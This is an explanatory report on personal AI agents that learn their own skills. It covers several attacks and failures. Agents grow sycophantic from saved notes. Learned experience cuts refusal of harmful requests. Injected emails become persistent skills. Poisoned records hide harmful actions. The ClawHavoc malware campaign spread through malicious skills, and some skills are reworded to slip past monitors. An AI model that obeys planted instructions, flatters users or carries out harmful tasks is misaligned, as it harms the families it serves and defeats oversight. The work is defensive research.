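There is better evidence that saved notes can change an agent's manner. Liang and colleagues had users describe a painful event, such as losing a pet, and ask for kindness rather than advice. The agents wrote notes about this and later compared pairs of poems in which the user had supposedly written the weaker one. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem in 21% of pairs without the notes and 55% with them. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. With notes from those conversations,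 Opus 4.7 found nonexistent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1% without them. A parent who asks an agent for sympathy could therefore get an unreliable assessment of a job application months later.

### How much safety and accuracy agents lose

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. They found it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Their memory test is closest to what OpenClaw and Hermes do. A coding agent worked on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

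Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, made similar comparisons with seven models. The agents' saved experience came entirely from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven models became less safe.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy instead. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from a series of visual puzzles, with access to the correct solutions, and rewrote the lessons over ten rounds. It then tried the same puzzles again.

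| Study | What the agent learned from | Measure | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Software repairs (Qwen3-Coder) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmless web tasks (GPT-4o) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmless web tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
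| Zhang and colleagues | Solved puzzles (GPT-5.4) | Puzzles solved | 58.5% | 38.5% |

The first row's 45-percentage-point drop in refusals somewhat overstates the practical harm, because the share of requests the agent carried out harmfully rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

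Zhao and colleagues checked whether longer prompts were just distracting the models. When they replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o still carried out 38% of harmful web tasks, compared with 51% when it learned as it worked. The content of the experience therefore caused the increase. Saved experience mostly describes how to complete a task, and seldom when to stop. Parents rarely ask for anything harmful, but the same tendency to act could weaken an instruction such as "Do not send them". Saving examples of refusals made the agents safer but worse at harmless tasks.

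In the puzzle experiment, repeatedly rewriting the lessons made GPT-5.4 less accurate. On 19 puzzles it had always solved without lessons, its accuracy fell to just over half after ten rounds. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one. The table uses a broader set of 33 puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them without lessons, which may inflate the "without learning" figure. But the choice of puzzles can't explain why accuracy also fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth.

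Newer models had a similar problem when they managed their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it lost some of the benefit of learning but still did better than without memory. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and not rewriting the lessons after every task. Hermes's small patches may lose less than full rewrites, but the researchers didn't test Hermes.

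*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did test Hermes and OpenClaw, along with two coding agents and several ways of learning skills. In the main experiment, which included malicious tasks, the agents later did something harmful in 13.1% of harmless tasks. The figure fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, which suggests that ordinary use is much less dangerous than the other studies might imply. However, in another experiment, the figure was 16% for two combinations of agent and learning method with no malicious tasks, one of them Hermes with its own learning system. The 1.5% and 16% figures are hard to reconcile, so the risk from harmless use remains uncertain.

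An agent that learns new skills can also lose some of its old abilities, but the measured loss is sometimes small. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents learn skills for algebra, then geometry, then number theory, in a library of limited size. Protecting useful old skills from deletion improved the final scores by only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

### A fixed skill can go stale

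The parent could avoid learned changes by turning learning off, but the skill may still stop working. Jiang and colleagues point out that a change to an online service or data format can break a skill that nobody has edited. If the mail service changes its command for archiving messages, a skill that doesn't update will fail every Monday until someone corrects the file. A learning agent can find the new command, save it and use it the following week.

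Keeping an agent's instructions predictable doesn't guarantee predictable results. A fixed skill keeps the instructions the same, but a learning agent may have to change them to keep getting the same result. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, argues that a fixed library forces its author to decide too much before anyone knows which skills will matter or how conditions will change.

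Learning helps less when nothing appears to fail. Suppose the school starts writing from a new address, but the skill the parent's agent uses still looks for the old one. The agent archives the school's messages as newsletters and finishes without an error. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes the same problem in skills for software projects, where a new release can make instructions wrong without producing an error message. The agent then has nothing to learn from until someone notices the mistake.

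One solution is to check directly whether a skill's assumptions about its surroundings still hold. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that finds these assumptions and tests them. For the inbox, it would be useful to check whether any message had arrived from the school's saved address in the past month. Jiang and colleagues found in February that current systems largely lacked such checks.

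### Tests that reveal drift

To detect drift, the user can rerun a fixed set of tasks after each change and compare the results. Programmers call this regression testing. The parent's saved inboxes from past Mondays would be a suitable set.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, describe a system that tests a lesson before saving it. For "archive invoices", it would need three sets of cases:

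- other invoices from the gym, where the lesson should help
- similar messages that need different treatment, such as the plumber's invoice
- messages the agent already handles correctly, such as those from the school

The system saves the lesson only if

G ≥ η, P_fail ≤ δ and D_reg ≤ β

G is the average improvement on the first set, P_fail is the share of failures on the second, and D_reg is the average loss on the third. The other symbols are limits chosen in advance. The lesson "archive invoices" would pass the first condition but fail the second. If the failures have a clear pattern, the system narrows the lesson once, perhaps to "archive invoices from the gym", and tests it again. In experiments with websites, apps and customer service, 3.6% of the lessons the system saved were harmful.

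An average score can hide drift. Suppose the agent handles 14 of 20 saved messages correctly. A new version of the skill fixes four mistakes with newsletters but wrongly archives two messages from the school. The score rises to 16, although the parent would probably prefer the old version. *SAGE* (2026) found that the usual rule of accepting any edit that improves the average allows such losses. Its stricter rule reduced the regression rate on one mathematics benchmark from 36.5% to 0% and also improved final scores.

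*FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for answering questions about company filings, requires every correct protected answer to stay correct. It also checks that a new skill doesn't run on requests outside its scope, a check that would help with the overlapping inbox skills.

For a personal agent, such a strict rule needs repeated runs. If an unchanged skill handles each of 20 messages correctly 90% of the time, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of making at least one mistake in a single pass, so the parent would reject most harmless changes. Running the old and new versions several times on each message makes it easier to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

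*ESCROW* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each category of task and keeps the old version if no update meets them all. A small allowed loss can still add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. With a 5% allowance, a skill that starts at 90% could fall to 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%, after ten accepted changes. Comparing every version with the same early one prevents this. Because OpenClaw keeps only the newest ten versions of a learned skill, the parent should save a separate copy of that early version.

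Reading the changes takes less work than running tests. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) uses a model to compare the old and new text and reject edits that remove or weaken useful rules without a good reason. This could catch the deletion of "Do not send them". But Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note seemed from its text did not consistently predict how often an agent would act unsafely. Hermes and OpenClaw have built-in checks that also look at a new lesson's text, and neither program reruns old tasks before using the lesson.

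*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that even a good set of tests protects only what it covers. The parent's set should therefore include a few requests unrelated to the inbox, such as paying a bill or cancelling a booking, to check that the agent still asks first. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, permission to skip a question about an old file affected decisions about payments.

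## Are learned skills safer than skills written by strangers?

So far, the mistakes in learned skills have been accidental, but someone can also put a harmful instruction into a skill on purpose. An agent that writes its own skills seems to have an advantage here, because its user has less reason to install any from a public registry such as ClawHub, where attackers have published hundreds of malicious skills.

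The advantage is real, but learning gives attackers another way to influence the agent, because it learns partly from text that other people wrote, such as emails and web pages. Instead of publishing a skill, an attacker may only need to send the family an email that the agent reads before it saves a lesson.

### ClawHavoc

"Human-authored" can mean the parent wrote the skill, but for an installed skill it usually means a stranger did. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing on ClawHub took only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and that no skill marketplace ties publishers to a verified identity.

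Attackers soon took advantage of this. Around the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc.

The skills looked useful. Some offered to summarise videos or track cryptocurrency, and 17 claimed to connect an agent to Google services such as Gmail and Calendar, which a parent setting up an inbox routine might search for. Their instructions included installing another program first, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, personal files, the keys used to connect to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. One malicious skill outside the campaign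 posed as a weather tool and sent away the file where the agent stored its credentials.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, and one account had published 677 of them. Koi's count rose to 824 by February 16, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The attackers had inflated download counts and ratings, so choosing a popular skill offered little protection.

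Koi gave ClawHub's security team a list of the malicious skills to remove. It also released Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list. Users had to be careful with security skills too, because the malicious skills Koi found later included fake security scanners.

### How common are malicious skills?

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary with the registry and the date. Koi's first audit implies that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, and its second implies about 8%. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for OpenClaw's first few weeks. But *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered 98,380 skills from two other registries in January and identified only 157 malicious ones, or 0.16%. ClawHub's early figures come from a registry under attack, so they are a poor guide to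 skills in general.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills and confirmed malicious intent in 95. Some of the others were harmless, and some were risky or suspicious without clear evidence that the author meant harm. Some of the more alarming statistics also cover more than malicious skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites one study that found critical issues in 13.4% of skills and another that found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. A vulnerability is a weakness someone could exploit, and careless authors create them too.

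Many malicious skills are near copies of each other. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns with the same aims as malware in older software registries. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from this collection, 193 remained.

There is little sign that other users check what they install. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June, almost twice as many as in March. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of sensitive abilities, most often running commands or using the network. A legitimate inbox skill needs some of these abilities too, so having them doesn't make a skill dangerous. But a typical skill, once installed, can do a lot on the user's computer without any public sign that someone has read it.

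### How an email can become a skill

A language model receives the user's request, the emails it reads and its saved notes as one stream of text, and it can't always tell which parts come from the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content the agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. If the agent saves nothing from the conversation, the instruction usually loses its influence when the conversation ends. But if the agent saves a lesson based on the instruction, later conversations can load the lesson without the original email, and it will look like something the agent worked out for itself.

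*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and Hermes. The researchers placed harmful instructions or false information in material such as emails, web pages and files, and checked whether the agent saved them. In a later session, they asked a related question to see whether the saved text affected the agent's behaviour. The last row of the table shows the two rates multiplied together for each kind of attack, then averaged.

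| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the planted text | 34% | 67% |
| Saved text affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both | about 5% | about 43% |

Hermes saved information more readily and loaded its memory at the start of every session, whereas the tested version of OpenClaw retrieved notes only when the agent searched for them. Hermes also turned planted procedures into skills in 58% of attempts, and 62% of those skills affected a later session.

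OpenClaw's lower figures are weak evidence about its current default, because the version that Dash and colleagues tested couldn't yet learn skills. They also used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may be harder or easier to fool. In addition, they gave the agent many of the planted texts directly instead of having it find them in a real inbox.

Attacks can cause harm other than theft. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates one in which an attacker planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent later refused a harmless request to write a simple program. A parent could easily mistake this refusal for an ordinary fault.

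### Repeated and misleading experience

Attackers can also plant false evidence in the records from which an agent learns. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems, SkillClaw and Trace2Skill, that write skills from records of past tasks. In 3 of every 30 records, the researchers made an unwanted action look like the reason a task had succeeded, or its absence look like the reason a task had failed. The action then appeared in the new skill in 91% of trials with SkillClaw and 61.5% with Trace2Skill. A single planted record was much less effective.

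These rates don't carry over to an agent that serves one family, because SkillClaw pools sessions from many users and Chen and colleagues had turned off its optional quality checks. They also examined only the text of the skills, without running them. But repetition still matters for a family, since anyone who can email the parent every week can supply the same false evidence several times.

In some attacks, no single message looks malicious. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes how an attacker can arrange a series of real successes so that the agent learns an action but not the conditions that made it right. The innocent "archive invoices" mistake also leaves out the conditions, so a parent who found that rule in a skill couldn't tell from its wording whether the agent had misunderstood a remark about the gym or an attacker had taught it the rule.

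Turning an experience into a skill can also hide an attack. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two learning systems records in which harmful actions looked like routine work, such as making a backup. A model that checked for malicious content flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills that one system, SkillX, wrote from them. With the other system, the rate fell from 100% to 44%.

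Deleting the original records didn't delete the skills. SkillX's poisoned skills affected 10 of 25 test tasks before the deletion and 8 afterwards. The test was small, and Ying and colleagues counted a task as affected if the system chose a skill that appeared to break the rules, without carrying out the action. But the parent should expect the same problem. Deleting a suspicious email from the inbox doesn't remove any lesson the agent drew from it.

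### When gratitude makes an agent easier to attack

An attacker can benefit from an agent's learning without influencing what it learns. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked OpenClaw to read a file or message and complete the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it did so. Such requests are normal. For example, a parent might tell an agent to read the school's email and follow any instructions in it.

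The researchers then gave the agent new messages containing a task from a stranger, while the user asked only for a report or summary. After 12 practice conversations, an agent running GPT-OSS-120B with learned skills carried out the stranger's task in 53.5% of tests, up from 4.7% before learning. Across four models, the average increase ranged from 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points. One learned skill included the rule "execute each instruction exactly once" for files that contained instructions, but dropped the condition that the user must ask for this.

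MetaClaw, the research system that combines learned skills with weight updates, produced these skills. OpenClaw's built-in reviewer works under different instructions and might have written a narrower rule. Still, the experiment included only honest requests and deserved thanks during learning, so a user can't prevent the problem just by keeping attackers away from learning.

More informative feedback helped a lot. In one test, when the researchers added conversations in which the user praised the agent for leaving an unrequested task alone, the attack rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 35.8% to 5.8%. Marking outside content with special boundaries, a common defence, only halved the rate. The parent could therefore tell the agent to act on the school's requests only when asked, and correct it whenever it acts on its own.

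### What scanners check

Some skill scanners look for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Others ask a language model to read the skill and judge its purpose, and several do both.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Researchers had constructed most of the malicious ones for earlier studies. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. ClawHub also uses scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent that did much better with a language model. The scanner with the best overall result was skill-vetter, a skill that guides an agent through an inspection. With the Qwen3.6 model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills, flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill.

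Error rates like these can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. The scanner would catch 93 of them but also flag about 624 harmless ones, so 87% of its warnings would be wrong. Among the skills it passed, only about 1 in 1,300 would be malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. Scanning is worthwhile for users willing to give up some harmless skills. But users may learn to ignore the warnings, especially since NVIDIA's scanner warns against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it has examined.

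Scanners have the most trouble with actions that are harmful in one setting and normal in another. More than a third of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined involved access to credentials or local data. For example, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key to the service that had issued it, which is how the service identifies its customers. Missed threats were also common. Tencent's scanner often detected the harmful behaviour in a malicious skill but then classified it as harmless or outside its scope.

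A learned skill can make this judgement even harder. Suppose an email leads the agent to add "send a copy of each invoice to the accountant" to a skill, with a stranger's address. Many families would want a rule like this, and the sentence contains no suspicious command. Only someone who knows the accountant's real address can see the problem.

Scanning skills one at a time also misses dangers that come from combining them, which is the subject of *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026). A skill that reads private messages and a skill that posts text online may both be harmless until an agent uses them together.

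Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed in June with human reviewers' judgements. The best scanner found 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst found 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that all three scanners passed, so a clean result from all three is weak evidence that a skill is safe. This doesn't mean that a quarter of ClawHub's approved skills are malicious, because the reviewers were looking for any clear concern, not only malice, and the sample came from a pool of just 276 skills.

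Both agents also have their own scanners. Hermes scans every skill from a registry before installing it, and the user can't override a verdict of "dangerous". It is less strict with skills it writes itself. Nous Research provides a separate setting for scanning these, but in the version they tested, Dash and colleagues found no check of a skill's content before Hermes saved it. OpenClaw now scans each learned change, which should catch obviously dangerous commands and exposed passwords but probably not the false accountant.

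A scanner could instead inspect emails and web pages before the agent learns from them. Dash and colleagues tested four programs that detect prompt injection. The best caught 68% of the planted texts, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 84% of those with recognisable signs of an attack, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience.

### What sandboxes and limited permissions add

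A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and connections. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to recognise a harmful skill. A skill can't read the family's photos from a sandbox that doesn't contain them, whatever its instructions. Hermes can run commands in a Docker container, which is one kind of sandbox.

But a sandbox mainly protects the computer, and a personal agent can do much of its harm in its user's accounts. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through services where the agent is already signed in, and a sandbox alone doesn't prevent this. Hermes also gives a skill's scripts access, inside the sandbox, to the secrets the skill declares it needs. The scripts may need these secrets to work, but a malicious skill could misuse them.

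Users therefore also need to limit what the agent's accounts can do. For the Monday inbox, the parent could connect the agent through an account that can read messages, archive them and save drafts, but not send anything. The agent then couldn't send the drafts from that account even if an attacker, or the agent itself, removed the rule "Do not send them" from the skill. This would also stop the false accountant, provided the agent had no other way to send data out. It wouldn't prevent a poisoned skill from archiving messages that the parent needs to see, because the routine requires permission to archive.

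Another option is to monitor what the agent does. Ying and colleagues tested a program that blocked actions matching a list of risky patterns. With SkillX, it stopped every attack in a sample of 15 tasks. With the second system, 85% of attacks still worked under the original list because the skills described the same actions in different words. After the researchers saw these failures and expanded the list, 20% still worked. Attackers could presumably find new wording too, but an agent that lacks permission for an action can't take it, however a skill describes it.

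### Three sources compared

| | Written by the user | Installed from a registry | Learned by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could tamper with it | Anyone who can change the user's files, and in Hermes the agent's own review | The publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | Anyone whose text the agent reads while working |
| How long harm could last | Until the user corrects the file | Until the user removes the skill and any malware, and changes stolen passwords | Until someone finds the lesson and every skill or note based on it |
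| How the user might notice | The file no longer matches what they wrote | A scanner warning, a public report or removal from the registry | A change notice, the skill's history or odd behaviour |

A learned skill is safer against attacks like ClawHavoc because no publisher could have packaged malware with it. But registry skills are easier for outsiders to check. Koi could examine all of ClawHub and warn everyone at once, whereas a learned skill may exist on only one family's computer, where no security company will see it.

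The experiments can't show which danger is greater overall, because they measure only how often an attack works once someone tries it. The registry counts show that attackers have published malicious skills on a large scale, but none of these studies measured how often attackers try to plant lessons in personal agents.

The three sources can also mix. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes an attack in which an agent makes its own copies of malicious material, which hides where the material came from. If the parent later uninstalled the original skill, such a copy could remain, with the agent listed as its author. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each saved item came from. Ying and colleagues want those records to follow every skill, so that anyone removing a bad source can also find the lessons based on it.

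A skill that the parent writes by hand is the hardest for an outsider to tamper with, as long as the agent doesn't edit it. OpenClaw's background learning doesn't edit handwritten skills, but Hermes's review can, so an instruction from a stranger's email could end up in the parent's file.

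## Do people trust an agent that changes?

The argument over whether software should learn from its user or wait for instructions began more than thirty years before OpenClaw changed its default. In the 1990s, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT's Media Laboratory, argued for software that learned its users' habits and built programs that did so. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disagreed because he thought people would do better with software they could control directly and predict.

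### Maes's learning agents

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described one assistant for email and another for scheduling meetings. Users could already write rules for such programs, but they had to notice the need for a rule, express it in an abstract language and update it as their habits changed. Programmers could build in the knowledge instead, but then it would be fixed. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to work better when a task was repetitive and different people did it differently, which is generally true of handling a family's email.

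Each time the user did something, the assistant stored the situation and the action as an example. When a new email arrived, it looked for the most similar examples, comparing features such as the sender and subject. It predicted an action from them and calculated its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d_p / n_p) / (d_o / n_o)) × n / N

Here d_p is the distance to the nearest example with the predicted action, and n_p is the number of close examples with that action. d_o and n_o are the same measures for other actions. N is the number of examples the assistant consults, and n is how many of them are close. A smaller distance means a better match.

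Suppose a newsletter arrives and the assistant consults five examples. In the first week, only three are close. The parent archived two of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.4, and kept one, at 0.6, so the confidence is (1 − 0.2/0.6) × 3/5 = 0.4. A month later, all five are close. The parent archived four, the nearest at 0.2, and kept one, at 0.6, so the confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.6) × 5/5, or about 0.92.

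The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the assistant made a suggestion, and above the "do-it" threshold, it acted on its own. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it would do nothing about the newsletter in the first week and archive it a month later. A user could set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were hard to reverse, and could ask for a report of everything the assistant had done without asking.

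Maes and Kozierok agreed with Shneiderman that a highly capable agent would make a new user feel out of control. They argued that gradual learning solved this, because the user could work out how the agent made decisions while it was still making few of them. The agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar cases in which the user had done the same thing. Unlike Hermes and OpenClaw, the agent kept the examples and never condensed them into rules. It would have stored a remark about the gym's invoices as an example about the gym, although it could still have mistaken the plumber's invoice for a similar case.

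Seven of the calendar agents worked through several months' worth of simulated meeting problems, and their predictions became mostly correct. But the users were simulated too, so this doesn't show whether people would trust the agents. Tests with real people had only just begun.

### Shneiderman's case for direct control

Shneiderman's alternative was direct manipulation, in which the user sees the relevant objects on the screen, acts on them by pointing, sees the result immediately and can reverse it. Dragging a file into a folder is an example.

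Shneiderman argued in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) that even occasional surprises from adaptive software did serious harm. After an unexpected change, users have to stop and find out what happened. They may become anxious because they can't predict the next change or restore the previous state. Asking permission before each change would help, but it would interrupt people's work. Shneiderman preferred to extend control panels, where users set the software's behaviour themselves, as a driver sets cruise control. For the parent, this might be a page of switches for newsletters, invoices and messages from the school.

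The paper relied more on argument than on measurement. Its evidence included pilots who switched off their automatic systems and people who didn't trust themselves to program a video recorder.

### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year. Maes argued that direct control was no longer enough. Twenty years earlier, she said, every file on a computer was there because its user had put it there. By 1997, the web was changing constantly, its new users had little training, and people had more to keep track of than they could manage. She concluded that they would have to delegate to software agents, as they already did to assistants and students.

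Shneiderman showed a display of about 1,500 films as coloured points, which users filtered with sliders for length, date and popularity. Maes replied that such displays suited well-organised data and professional users. There are also jobs people don't want to do, however good the controls are. Maes, for example, would not repair a car engine even with a perfect interface.

Maes also used this comparison to address control. A car owner leaves the details to the mechanic but still decides what needs fixing. Maes conceded that delegating means giving up some control, and that people who delegate a job may never learn to do it. But she thought users should be able to understand what an agent does and bypass it when they want to.

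Shneiderman conceded "half a point" in return. He accepted that software could adapt "below the table", the way a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the user's actions still had predictable results. A learned skill that replaced an outdated command for archiving mail would meet this condition, but one that changed which messages the parent saw would not.

They disagreed more sharply about responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would lead people to blame the computer for failures that operators or programmers had caused. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for their agents, as they do for other software. This answer is less convincing when an agent follows a rule that the user has never seen. Shneiderman also asked designers to let users see what the software had recorded about them. The readable skill files in OpenClaw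 and Hermes partly meet this request.

By the end, both speakers wanted good direct controls and agents that users could understand. One remaining difference was in the mistakes they had in mind. Maes had deliberately worked on problems where an error cost little, such as recommending the wrong web page, because it would be hard to build agents that were always right. An agent with access to a mailbox can make much more expensive mistakes. Decades later, Maes was still optimistic about agents but worried that their engineers neglected human-design issues and that users trusted AI answers when they shouldn't, as Rogers reported in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*

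### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine the two approaches. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read the user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start a task.

For each message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then act, ask or do nothing, and it chose the option with the highest expected value:

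expected value = p × (value if the user wants the action) + (1 − p) × (value if not)

The parent's agent could use the same calculation. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrongly archiving a newsletter is a small mistake because the parent can retrieve it, but nobody can take back a reply sent to the school.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 1.0 | 0.5 |
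| Send a reply | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, the agent should do nothing when p is below 43%. It should archive the newsletter without asking when p is above 50%, but send the reply without asking only when p is above 78%. If it is 60% sure in both cases, it should archive the newsletter and ask about the reply.

Users could change LookOut's values or set the thresholds themselves, and decide when it retrained on their behaviour. Horvitz's twelve principles also covered timing and caution. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, to give the user time to read it. If it couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. When it guessed wrongly, the user could easily correct or dismiss the result.

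This method addresses part of Shneiderman's complaint about interruptions, because the software asks only when the answer is worth the interruption. But LookOut handled one appointment at a time, whereas a wrong lesson in a skill can affect many runs before someone notices. The agent would therefore need to assign a much lower value to saving an unwanted rule than to making the same mistake once.

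### Experiments with adaptive software

Early experiments gave Shneiderman some support. In one comparison, people generally preferred menus they could customise over menus that adapted automatically, and the adaptive menus were no faster.

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people cared more about predictability or accuracy. The researchers added a toolbar to a version of Microsoft Word and asked 23 people to find and click a series of buttons. The toolbar always showed eight buttons, which changed as people worked. The ordinary toolbars and menus stayed where they were.

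In the predictable conditions, the extra toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the others, its contents changed at random, to imitate an algorithm that nobody could understand. The researchers arranged the sequences so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Each participant tried all four combinations, clicking 60 times in each, and rated them on a seven-point scale.

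| Toolbar | Accuracy | Time taken | Useful | Frustrating | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 196 s | 3.36 | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random | 70% | 176 s | 4.77 | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable | 50% | 199 s | 3.73 | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Predictable | 70% | 177 s | 4.77 | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Both predictability and accuracy made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them faster. Accuracy also made them more willing to use the extra toolbar. When it contained the right button, they used it 71% of the time at 50% accuracy and 86% of the time at 70% accuracy. People found the random toolbar with 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50%, although Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use.

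This is good evidence that people will accept some unpredictability in exchange for better help, at least when mistakes do little harm. After a wrong guess, participants only had to glance at the far side of the screen, and the familiar buttons were always available. If an agent archives a message from the school, the parent may not know to look for it. Each set of clicks also took only a few minutes, with the accuracy fixed in advance, so participants never had to decide whether to keep trusting a toolbar that had become worse.

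More worryingly, the interviews showed that people often noticed the toolbar behaved randomly but still assumed it was trying to "guess" or "help". A user could make the same mistake about an agent and look for a good reason behind a change that has none.

The same group's earlier *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) compared two designs. One copied useful buttons to a separate area, and the other moved them within the familiar layout. Users worked faster with both designs at 70% adaptation accuracy than at 30%. They complained that the moving buttons made the layout unstable and that the copied ones were hard to discover. OpenClaw's unannounced drafts are similarly hard to discover.

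### Do explanations and corrections help?

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction advise designers to personalise software by learning from people's actions over time, but to limit disruptive changes when it updates or adapts. They also recommend global controls over what the software monitors and how it behaves. They don't include a rule for deciding when a change to a skill is too disruptive.

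AI Engineer's *Personal Agents* points out that the guidelines also recommend letting users give specific feedback and telling them how it will affect later behaviour. One of its examples is Calendar Apprentice, a scheduling program from 1994 that a handful of people used for about five user-years in total. When someone shortened a proposed meeting from 60 minutes to 30, the program learned from the correction, but it alone didn't show whether that person wanted shorter meetings in general or just had an unusual one that day.

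AI Engineer therefore recommends separate controls for correcting one result and for changing future behaviour. If the parent could specify that the remark about the gym applied only to the gym, the agent would have less reason to write "archive invoices". In Hermes and OpenClaw, the reviewing model usually has to infer how widely a correction applies.

People can also misunderstand rules they have agreed to. AI Engineer cites a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, in which 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant with standing permissions. Some misunderstood what a permission covered or assumed it would expire, and only a minority used the permission review feature during their sessions. Being able to inspect and correct an agent gives users control only if they do so.

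The evidence on explanations is mixed too. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites work by Khurana and colleagues suggesting that explanations can make a chatbot more useful and increase trust in it. It also cites Virk and Liu, who found that people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-written analyses of code, even after being warned that the AI made mistakes. An explanation can therefore increase trust without making users better at finding errors. The parent might be reassured by a short reason beside "archive invoices" when they should question it.

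Who starts the process also seems to matter. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start a delegation themselves. By that reasoning, a parent who types "/learn" should feel more comfortable with the new skill than one who discovers that a background review wrote it, even though both skills could contain the same mistake.

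### Trust and justified trust

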